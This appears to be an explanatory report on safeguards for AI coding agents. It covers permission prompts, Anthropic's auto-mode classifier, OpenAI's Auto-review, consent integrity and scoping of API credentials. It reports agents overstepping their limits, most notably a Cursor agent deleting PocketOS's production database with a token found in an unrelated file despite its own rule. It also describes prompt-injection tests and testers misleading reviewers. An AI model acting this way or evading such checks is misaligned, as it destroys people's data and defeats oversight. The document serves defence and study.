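To measure how much people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Auto mode's approval classifier judged the same commands:

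| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89% for the classifier. Having a tester check whatever the classifier allowed would have stopped only six more dangerous commands. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

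Anthropic ran this study and sells the product that did better in it. The testers worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so a bad approval had no consequences for them, and a developer guarding a real database may read more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't say how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the study. These are good reasons to doubt the exact numbers, though to overturn the result, these problems would have to account for a more than sixfold difference.

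Anthropic's evidence from real work supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own modes and may have preferred manual approval for riskier work, which would raise the rate of harm in those sessions.

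An independent experiment suggests that better approval prompts would help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the report.

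| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With only 20 people for each type of prompt, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The overall improvement is less likely to be, but people took about twice as long to decide.

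Even with the short description, these volunteers rejected 45% of unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. This is probably because half the requests were unsafe and the volunteers had nothing else to do. In ordinary work, dangerous requests are rare and interrupt other tasks. Approval prompts are therefore most useful when users see few of them and each one explains what will happen.

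An agent can ask for approval less often by asking about a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most of the 15 commercial systems it examined ask about single commands or calls, while Devin asks the user to approve a plan and later the finished code change. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people do read plans, but it is weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous step, because users often reject a plan when they want a different design. The agent may also later need a command that wasn't in the plan.

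### How auto mode decides

Auto mode became Claude Code's default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and version 2.1.283 extended this to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic describes three tiers of action, of which only the last reaches the classifier. A request passes through these steps:

1. **The user's rules.** The harness applies deny rules and specific ask rules first. An ask rule brings up a prompt for the user even in auto mode.
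2. **Tier 1, safe tools.** File reads, searches and other tools that can't change anything run immediately. So do commands that match a narrow allow rule.
3. **Tier 2, project edits.** The agent can edit ordinary files inside the project without review, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits through version control.
4. **Tier 3, the classifier.** Everything else goes to the second model, including other shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A fast filter gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If it says to block, the model considers the same request again, this time reasoning through it before deciding.
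5. **After a block.** The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If no user is present, the harness ends the process.
6. **Screening of results.** Before a tool's output reaches the agent, a separate check looks for planted instructions. If it finds any, it adds a warning, but the agent still receives the text.

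The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool outputs, which might contain planted text. If an agent reads a web page and then tries to send passwords to a stranger's server, the classifier can block the transfer without reading the page.

This protection deprives the classifier of some useful context. In the earlier "cancel my job" example, the classifier can't distinguish a job name the agent looked up from one it guessed. Anthropic tried including tool output and the agent's messages, but the classifier then did worse on overeager actions. When given only the tool calls, it caught more dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic has since added a few selected facts, such as whether a repository is public and whether a Git command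 would discard unsaved work.

An agent can also delegate part of a task to another agent, called a subagent. The classifier checks the task before the handover because, inside the subagent, the main agent's instructions look like the user's. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did and can attach a warning to the result.

Anthropic uses auto mode internally and gives examples of actions it has blocked. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another case, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster. In a third, Claude asked for an administrator role when the user wanted read-only access to billing.

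### What the error rates mean over 10,000 actions

An approval classifier can err by blocking a safe action or allowing a dangerous one. In March 2026 Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its own employees' sessions and on 52 dangerous actions that overeager agents had actually attempted. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls and missed 17% of the dangerous actions. Because the test included only 52 dangerous actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be between roughly 9% and 30%.

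Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. At Anthropic's measured rates, the outcome would be roughly as follows:

| Approver | Safe actions blocked | Dangerous actions that run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| The fast filter alone | 850 | Fewer than 1 |
| The full classifier | 40 | 2 |

The reasoning stage avoids about 810 false blocks and lets roughly one more dangerous action through. About 40 of the remaining 48 blocks are still mistakes, because safe actions are much more common than dangerous ones. A user who checks these blocks will usually find the agent was right, and may start overriding them without much thought. A person who caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, would let about nine of the 10 run.

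Whether two dangerous actions are acceptable depends on what they can affect. In a disposable container with no credentials, they may set the work back an hour, but on a production database even one could be unacceptable. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the agent overwrites the branch's history, which the user didn't ask it to do.

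The classifier has done worst on vague requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the goal was clear but the target, scope or risk level wasn't. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because 36.8% of all changes were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. Among the 160 actions it did evaluate, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

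Ji and colleagues chose these tasks to be hard, and they tested an early version of auto mode in April, so the 81% miss rate isn't typical. But people often give vague instructions. Users can reduce the problem by naming the target and the action. Under Anthropic's current rules, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise rewriting a branch's published history, but a direct request to force-push that branch does.

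Anthropic published two outside tests in August 2026. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks in the second round, which makes it less likely that the classifier had only learned to recognise particular examples. Anthropic calls this work a pilot and doesn't say who paid for it.

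Anthropic commissioned the Trajectory Labs test, in which all 720 injection attempts failed. The result is weaker evidence for auto mode than it seems, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks off, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

Rehberger's later success against auto mode comes from too few attempts to give a reliable success rate. Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger ran each version only five times, and that three or four of those runs succeeded.

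### Codex's reviewer at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, starts from the sandbox. Codex can do anything the sandbox permits without review. When it needs to go further, for example to contact a blocked website, a second Codex agent decides whether to allow it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

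- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- 720 asked to go outside it, and the reviewer approved 713 of them.
- The reviewer denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three. The strongest argument for setting up a sandbox before choosing an approver is that it removes most of the prompts without anyone having to judge them.

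On test cases that OpenAI generated, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions. It denied 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection when the attack tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. That rate fell to 90.2% when deletions and data tampering were included, though Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the extra misses weren't serious. Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from real incidents, so comparing it with these results doesn't show which product is safer. The Trajectory Labs test compared the two products directly. In that test, Auto-review cut the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published those figures.

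Auto-review's reviewer gets more information than auto mode's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer receives relevant tool output and the agent's visible messages, and it can look up missing facts without changing anything. It could therefore check where a job's name came from, but text planted in a tool's output can also reach it.

The reviewer stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or after 10 in the last 50 reviews. A user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry again.

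Auto-review checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so it doesn't catch an agent deleting the wrong files inside its own workspace. In effect, the operator has approved everything the sandbox permits in advance. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving harmful commands, and they warn that it isn't a defence against a model that hides its intentions.

Some users would like an option between answering constant prompts and trusting a model they can't inspect. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and also examined five commercial agents. It found that AI guardrails were usually the only alternative to repeated requests, and that users couldn't always control those guardrails. Auto mode and Auto-review let users edit the policy, which is some improvement.

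### When the approved action is not the one that runs

An approval protects the user only if the action that runs is the one they thought they were approving. This can fail when the agent writes the description in the approval prompt, because text planted by an attacker can lead it to describe a harmful command as harmless. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) notes that vendors who received a report of this attack regarded it as outside the threats they defend against.

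Weng sets out four conditions for what he calls consent integrity:

- Trusted software outside the agent writes the description, based on the real action.
- The description covers the facts that matter for security, such as whether the action reads credentials, sends data out or deletes something permanently.
- The agent can't alter the prompt or answer it on the user's behalf.
- The approval applies only to that exact action.

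Banks and hardware wallet makers already use a separate trusted screen to show customers the payment they are about to authorise. A payment is easier to describe than a shell command, because it consists of an amount and a recipient, whereas a command can start a program that nobody has read.

Weng built a prototype that describes commands and labels those it can't interpret as "uninspectable". It allowed 10.0% of 1,330 known misuses of ordinary tools without a warning, and marked 87.0% of a separate set of 28,798 normal commands as uninspectable. Trusting more tools would reduce the number of approval prompts but let more misuse through. The prototype also assumes that every action the agent takes passes through it, which a sandbox would have to guarantee.

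An accurate description of a command may still leave out its effects. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, set up a project with a hook that adds every changed file to each commit. The user had approved one exact Git command to save the agent's work. In nine of 20 runs (45%), the approved command also committed a scratch file that the user hadn't meant to save, even though there was no attacker. Wang built the project to produce this problem, so that rate doesn't measure how often it happens in everyday work.

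Wang also tested a token that ties an approval to one person, agent, session and command. In recorded runs, the token stopped every attempt by a subagent to use an approval the user had given the main agent. It made no significant difference to the commit, because nothing about the command had changed.

The approver would have to know what the command does in that project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two projects that use the same command to clear old build files. In one, the command deletes only those files, but in the other, the project's build script also deletes the source code. Auto mode's classifier can take account of a script the agent wrote earlier in the session, because the agent wrote it through a tool call, but it can't take account of a script that came with the project.

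Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, first runs a command in a container with no network connection, records what the command changed or tried to contact, and shows this record to a second model. If that model approves, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the container to its earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

Caper's evaluation used 102 tasks with hidden harm, each paired with a harmless version that used the same command. With the classifier design from Anthropic's auto mode, 62.7% of the harmful tasks caused damage, compared with 6.9% with Caper. Both ran on the same substitute models from other companies, so the 62.7% figure doesn't measure the performance of the product Anthropic sells. The more useful result is that one approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions when it was given only the conversation and the command, but 1.0% when it was also shown the effects.

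Caper can reverse only what happens inside the container, not a sent email or a change to a remote database. A program that detects the test could delay its harmful actions until later. Caper also checks one command at a time, so an attacker might spread the harm across several commands.

In the invoice scenario, the harm is spread over several steps. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file, so it can detect that the report contains raw invoice rows. When the monitor was allowed to block actions, unsafe results fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. Few products offer this kind of tracking, so for now an operator should treat any file an agent has assembled from restricted data as restricted.

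### Sorting actions into run, classify, ask and forbid

An operator can sort actions by how easy they are to undo and how far their effects reach. An action is easy to undo if someone can quickly restore the earlier state from a copy that the agent can't alter. Its reach is whatever it affects beyond the agent's workspace.

| | The agent's workspace | Shared systems inside the organisation | Production, customers or the public |
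|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | **Run:** edit a source file that Git tracks | **Classify:** push to the agent's own branch | **Ask:** change a setting on the live website |
| Slow or costly to undo | **Classify:** reset the test database | **Ask:** cancel a job on a shared cluster | **Ask:** release a new version |
| Impossible to undo | **Ask:** delete files that have no backup | **Ask:** delete shared records that have no backup | **Forbid:** send confidential data outside the company |

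Most cells in the table are marked "ask", but most of a coding agent's actions fall in the top left corner. An agent whose job is to write to customers has to be able to send messages, so for that agent the bottom right corner changes from "forbidden" to "ask" for messages. Sending out credentials stays forbidden.

Operators should forbid actions that weaken the controls themselves, such as an agent editing its own permission file or switching off logs or monitoring, even when the table would allow them. The table would let an agent edit its permission file without approval because the change stays on one machine and is easy to undo. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for scientists that accounts for this risk. By default, its agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking but need approval to write anywhere else in the home directory, where a change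 could loosen their permissions. Submitting a job to the computing system always requires approval, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

Each category needs a different kind of enforcement:

- **Run:** the sandbox should set the limit, so that a mistake stays in the workspace.
- **Classify:** the operator should tell the classifier which repositories and services the organisation trusts, because it treats unlisted ones as external.
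- **Ask:** because an ask rule can miss a reworded command, Anthropic suggests adding a script that checks the full command.
- **Forbid:** the rule belongs in centrally managed deny settings or in the remote service. A written instruction to the classifier is weaker, because a developer's own exception can override some of the organisation's blocks.

The approver should be someone who can judge the action's effect. A developer can approve deleting files in their own workspace, but they may not know who else uses a shared database, so its owner should decide about deletions there. If the agent works overnight and nobody is available to approve a step, it has to leave that step undone until morning.

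Customer accounts in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), published by Anthropic, suggest that companies using auto mode already make similar exceptions. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto returns to checking each action by hand when working on production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and engineers at the self-driving company Nuro deny the most dangerous deletion commands outright.

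An operator should also count how many prompts each person receives. If routine actions keep triggering prompts, OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox to cover those actions, which is safer than getting the approver used to saying yes. The remaining prompts should show the exact action, any restriction the user set and the combined effect of the steps so far. An organisation can check whether people still read the prompts by repeating Anthropic's method on a small scale, occasionally showing a prompt that describes a dangerous command but runs nothing.

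## Giving an agent API credentials

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent used a single nine-second request to Railway, which hosted the database. It made the request with an API token that PocketOS had created for a different job.

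Sandboxes and approval prompts work on the machine where the agent runs, but a credential is used on someone else's service, which usually receives no information about the agent, its task or its limits. Whoever creates the credential therefore makes most of the important decisions: whose identity it carries, what it permits, how long it lasts and whether the agent ever sees it.

### What happened at PocketOS

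The founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about 30 hours after the deletion. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of disk storage, and found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could delete anything.

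Railway's API deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. The volume held production data, and the backups that PocketOS could see were stored with it, so they were deleted too. The newest copy the company could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

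When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had broken its rule against running destructive commands nobody had requested. Many reports called this a confession. The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model composes such an account afterwards from the text in its context. But the rule did exist, and it didn't prevent the agent from sending the deletion request.

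Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's on how the deletion happened but differs on two points.

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no scopes, so every token could do everything. Abdelwahab lists three types of token, covering a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token can be limited to one environment, such as staging. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make this obvious. Crane and Abdelwahab each have a point. A staging token would have protected production, but a token for managing the live site's domains has to work in production, so it also needs a limit on what it can do. The three ordinary types limit where a token works, and Abdelwahab mentions limits on particular operations only for apps that connect through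 OAuth, a delegation system explained below.

The other disagreement was about the backups, which Crane believed were gone. The deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps disaster-recovery copies at another site. Tom's Hardware reported that Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* adds that the recovery took less than an hour once Railway's chief executive stepped in. Earlier coverage, such as heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, describes PocketOS running on the three-month-old backup.

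PocketOS couldn't have counted on this recovery. Another customer's volume had disappeared on 13 April, and in the support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard. In a later thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data inside a database asked for the same recovery as PocketOS, also unsuccessfully. Staff replied that these were "two very different scenarios". Railway keeps snapshots of volumes for events such as the loss of a whole volume, but an agent with a database password can destroy the contents and leave the volume in place.

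Several controls were missing at once:

| Missing control | What happened without it | Who could have added it |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of staging from production | An agent working on staging could read a token that worked in production | PocketOS |
| Narrow scope | A token for domains covered the whole account | PocketOS and Railway |
| Short lifetime | A token left over from another job still worked | PocketOS and Railway |
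| Custody outside the agent's reach | The token was in an ordinary file | PocketOS |
| Confirmation of destructive requests | The API deleted the volume at once | Railway |
| Time to undo | The dashboard allowed 48 hours, the API none | Railway |
| Backups out of the token's reach | PocketOS had no recent copy of its own elsewhere | PocketOS |

Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, and it also delays deleting the backups. With the delay, recovering from this incident would have taken a few minutes. The delay wouldn't stop an agent with the same token from reading customer data or changing settings, so the controls on the credential itself still matter.

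### Whose identity the credential carries

An agent can act as the user, as itself, or as itself on behalf of a named user. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on how systems decide what an agent may do. They argue that each consequential action should be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three requirements.

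| Identity on the request | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | Works with almost every service today | The agent gets everything the user may do, and the log can't tell them apart |
| The agent's own | The log names the agent, and an administrator can cut it off separately | Anyone who can direct the agent can use its permissions |
| Both | The service can require that user and agent each have permission | Services and companies don't yet agree on a format |

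An agent on a developer's laptop runs under the user's identity by default. This is tolerable for a short task that the user is watching, provided the user's own access is modest. When an agent runs unattended under the user's identity, an investigator cannot tell whether a person or the agent made a change.

Giving the agent its own account solves that problem but can create a confused deputy. Suppose an agent that answers questions in a company's chat can read salary records because the payroll team uses it. If an engineer who can't open those records asks the agent for them, the payroll system allows the request because it comes from the agent's account. NVIDIA's testers found agents with this weakness.

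One remedy is to run a separate copy of the agent for each person. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that binds each running agent to one user and one task. The platform creates a network identity when the agent starts and deletes it when the agent stops, which by default happens after five idle minutes. A stolen identity therefore soon stops working, and people reading the log can tell one run from another. The paper compares the platform's features with those of four others, but it doesn't report any attacks on the platform.

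The other remedy is to put both identities on each request. The standard for this is token exchange, set out by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. It works roughly like this:

1. The user logs in, and the agent's software receives a token that names the user.
2. The software also holds a token that identifies the agent.
3. It sends both to an authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, and asks for a new token to use at a particular service.
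4. The authorisation server checks whether this agent may act for this user. If so, it issues a token that names the user as the subject and the agent as the party acting.
5. The service reads both names. It can refuse the engineer's request for salary records even though the agent may read them for the payroll team.

The standard calls this delegation. It also allows impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the user, so the service can't detect that an agent was involved. Delegation is nearly always the better choice for agents.

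Delegation is harder when an agent hands work to other agents or calls a service at another company. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards have the building blocks but no consistent way to represent who is acting for whom across different kinds of token. According to *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a token issued through token exchange can list earlier agents in the chain, but there are no common rules for preserving or checking that list. Both documents are proposals for new standards. A company that controls its own authorisation server and services can use delegation internally now, but it shouldn't assume that an outside service will check the agent's name as well as the user's.

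### How OAuth delegates part of a user's access

OAuth lets a person give software limited access to an account without handing over the password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses it for remote tool servers. Suppose the developer with the failing tests wants the agent to read bug reports through a remote tool server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), which dates from July, the connection works like this:

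1. The agent's software contacts the tool server without a token. The server refuses, names the authorisation server to use and should also name the scope it requires, such as reading issues.
2. The software opens the developer's browser at the authorisation server. Its request names the scope and the tool server it wants to use.
3. The developer logs in and approves the request. The password goes only to the authorisation server.
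4. The browser returns a temporary code. The software exchanges it for an access token, proving as it does so that it is the program that started the process. A thief who intercepts the code can't supply that proof.
5. The software sends the access token with every request. The tool server checks that the token is valid, was issued for this server and covers the requested operation.

The last step's check on who the token is for is called audience restriction. Without it, a token for one service may work at another. If the developer connects the agent to a malicious tool server, that server receives a token it could try at the company's document store. With audience restriction, the document store rejects the token because it names a different destination. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires the agent's software to name the destination in every request for a token, and requires servers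 to reject tokens meant for anyone else. The authorisation server must also support the feature, and MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that some may not.

The protocol distinguishes requirements from recommendations, and the difference affects how much an operator can assume:

| Rule | Status | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Name the destination when requesting a token | Required | A token that works at several services |
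| Reject tokens issued for another service | Required | Reuse of a token somewhere else |
| Never forward the agent's token to another service | Required | Bypassed checks and misleading logs |
| Prove that the program redeeming a code is the one that asked for it | Required | Use of an intercepted code |
| Check which authorisation server replied, if the reply names it | Required | Sending a code to an attacker's server |
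| Replace the refresh token each time it is used | Required for software that can't keep its own secret | Long use of a stolen refresh token |
| Issue short-lived access tokens | Recommended | Long use of a stolen access token |
| Request only the scopes the task needs | Recommended | Unnecessary access |

Checking which server replied became a requirement in July 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The check matters more for agents than for most software because one agent may connect to many tool servers run by different organisations.

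MCP authorisation is optional for remote tool servers, and servers on the user's own machine shouldn't use it. Local servers usually take their credentials from the environment, where any command the agent runs may find them. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* examined a sample set-up for a server that connects to Jira and Confluence, workplace tools for tracking tasks and writing documentation. The sample stored the API tokens for both in a plain text file. Trend Micro suggests starting the server through a small script that fetches the tokens from a vault. An operator who hears that a product "supports MCP authorisation" should still ask whether the tool server is remote or local.

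### Scope: operations, resources and environment

A credential's scope should limit the operations it allows, the resources it can reach, and the environment it works in. A credential that is narrow in two of these respects can still be dangerous because of the third. For example, a read-only credential for a single production database may expose every customer record. A credential that can delete anything in staging may be harmless, unless staging shares a storage volume with production.

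The best way to choose a scope is to list the requests the task needs and find the smallest scope that covers them. PocketOS's domain job needed only two requests, adding a domain and removing one. If a service offers no scope that narrow, as seems to have been true of Railway's ordinary tokens, the operator can keep the job away from the agent or put a proxy that accepts only the listed requests in front of the service.

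MCP lets users give an agent limited access at first and expand it as needed. If a request needs a scope that the token lacks, the server rejects the request and identifies the missing scope, and the software can ask the user to approve a new token.

Requesting scopes only as tasks need them can still let permissions accumulate. The software should request new scopes together with all the earlier ones, so that the agent doesn't lose permissions it may still need. After a month of small approvals, the token may permit reading, editing and deleting, although no single task needed all three and the user never considered them together. Revoking the authorisation between unrelated tasks and starting again from the smallest scope prevents this build-up.

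The agent's first request for scopes can also be too broad. When a server doesn't specify the required scopes, the agent's software requests every scope on the server's published list. That list should contain only the minimum for basic use, but the server's developer decides what counts as basic.

Even an exact scope restricts only individual requests. A token that may read one customer's record for support purposes can usually read the next one too, and an agent can read a hundred thousand overnight. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on aggregation, meaning what many permitted actions add up to, as one of the main unsolved problems. A limit on requests per hour is crude, but many services and proxies can enforce one.

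### Lifetime and stolen copies

A 90-day API key lasts 8,640 times as long as a 15-minute token. If a thief is equally likely to copy a credential at any moment of its life, a stolen key will work for another 45 days on average, and a stolen token for another seven and a half minutes.

Short credential lifetimes are most effective against forgotten copies. In the PocketOS case, if the token created for the domain job had lasted 15 minutes, it would almost certainly have expired before the agent found it. Short lifetimes offer much less protection when the agent is already using the credential. The deletion took nine seconds, well within a 15-minute lifetime.

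Long-lived credentials are common and stay usable for years. The security company GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, according to a commentary in SC Media. Secrets for AI services were up 81%. Of the secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as working in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian sells secret detection, and its figures depend on what its software recognises. SC Media reports that new secrets rose 34% in a year, but GitGuardian's published count of 23.8 million for 2024 implies a rise of about 20%, so the company has probably revised its earlier total. The 64% figure is more useful here because it covers only credentials that had already been confirmed as working.

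An agent often works for longer than a 15-minute access token lasts, so OAuth can also supply a refresh token, which the software exchanges for new access tokens. Storing the two together undoes most of the benefit of short-lived access tokens. If a thief copies a file containing both, and the refresh token lasts 90 days, the thief can keep requesting new access tokens for up to 90 days, which brings the exposure back to 2,160 hours.

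Replacing the refresh token at each use helps limit the harm from a stolen copy. Once the agent's software uses the token, the copy stops working. If the thief uses it first, the software's next attempt fails, and the authorisation server can then detect that two parties hold the same token. But if the agent sits idle over a weekend, the thief has two days before that happens. It is safer to keep the refresh token where the agent's commands can't read it, and to give the agent only the access token or no token at all.

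Another defence makes a stolen copy useless on its own. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, defined a way to tie a token to the software that requested it, which makes it a sender-constrained token:

1. The software creates a pair of linked keys, one private and one public, and keeps the private key.
2. When it requests a token, the authorisation server ties the new token to the public key.
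3. With each request to a service, the software sends the token and a short message signed with the private key.
4. The service checks the signature against the public key tied to the token, and refuses the request if they don't match.

Unlike a bearer token, a sender-constrained token that leaks into a log or a model provider's records is of little use to whoever finds it. This protection fails if the private key is stored in a file next to the token. It also doesn't stop the agent itself from misusing the token, because the agent can use the software that holds the key. MCP's current specification calls for bearer tokens, so an operator can't expect this protection from an ordinary tool server.

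### Keeping the secret away from the agent

An agent can use a credential without having access to it. In the simplest arrangement, the tool server holds the credential and the agent can only call the server's tools. Agyn runs each tool server in its own container, with its own files and processes, and supplies the credential only to the container that needs it, never to the agent's container.

A credential proxy also protects credentials when the agent composes its own requests. The agent sends a request that names a stored connection, such as "GitHub", but contains no credential. The proxy checks that the request is going to the address registered for that connection, adds the credential and forwards the request. It then returns the service's response to the agent. Because the agent doesn't have the GitHub token, it can't print the token if planted text tells it to.

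*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on such a proxy, a commercial product called Corvic Security Vault. The researchers ran both on 27 September 2026 inside the product's sandbox, where agents' Python code runs. One experiment used a connection to GitHub, and the other used a connection to FRED, a database of economic statistics. Each followed a fixed list of probes, and the researchers wrote down the expected result of each probe before running it.

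The design guarded against an easy mistake. A sandbox with no network connection would leak nothing and would pass every test for leaks. So the researchers also required a request to GitHub to succeed, using code that contained no credential. It did, and GitHub recognised the account. They then looked for the credential everywhere the code might find it:

- None of the 20 environment variables contained a recognisable secret, and none of 12 common locations for credential files existed.
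- Three websites that repeat back whatever they receive showed no credential in the requests that reached them.
- A request to OpenAI's API failed for lack of a credential, so the proxy hadn't attached the GitHub one.
- Two local addresses from which cloud servers can obtain credentials didn't respond.

All 16 probes had the expected security result, but the FRED connection didn't work. The vault put the key in the wrong part of the request, so FRED rejected it. Nothing leaked, but the failure still matters because a developer whose connection doesn't work may paste the key into the chat instead.

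Kenney and colleagues work for the company that makes the vault. Their 16 probes tested whether this one product works as designed, but didn't measure how often it would fail. They didn't test web addresses that redirect to another site, or a service that an attacker has taken over. They also didn't run any prompt injection attacks, though they say doing so would be the most valuable next step.

They also scored eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact on scales of one to five. These scores are the researchers' judgements, but the pattern makes sense:

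| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| The agent's code finds a credential where it runs | 20 | 4 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Planted text redirects the agent | 25 | 12 |
| The connection has more access than it needs | 20 | 15 |

The vault does little to reduce the last threat, because a token with permission to delete has that permission wherever it is stored. If PocketOS had kept its domain token in a vault and given the staging agent no connection to Railway, the agent would not have found the token. But if PocketOS had given the agent a connection that used the same account-wide token, the proxy would have attached the token to the deletion request and forwarded the request.

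Railway's remote tool server restricts an agent only if the agent has no other way to reach Railway. The server needs no tokens on disk, issues short-lived ones and lets users choose which projects to open to an agent. Abdelwahab writes that because the server offers only a fixed set of tools, an agent can't "go rogue". However, the agent at PocketOS used a leftover token to send a request directly to Railway's API.

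### When the proxy becomes the confused deputy

Like Hardy's compiler, a credential proxy has broad authority and acts on requests from others. If it checks only the destination, anyone who can steer the agent can do anything the stored credentials permit there. Kenney and colleagues recommend that fixed rules outside the model also check each request's method, path, amount of data and user. With such rules, the proxy for PocketOS's domain job would accept a request to add a domain but refuse one to delete a volume, even if the stored token gave access to the whole account.

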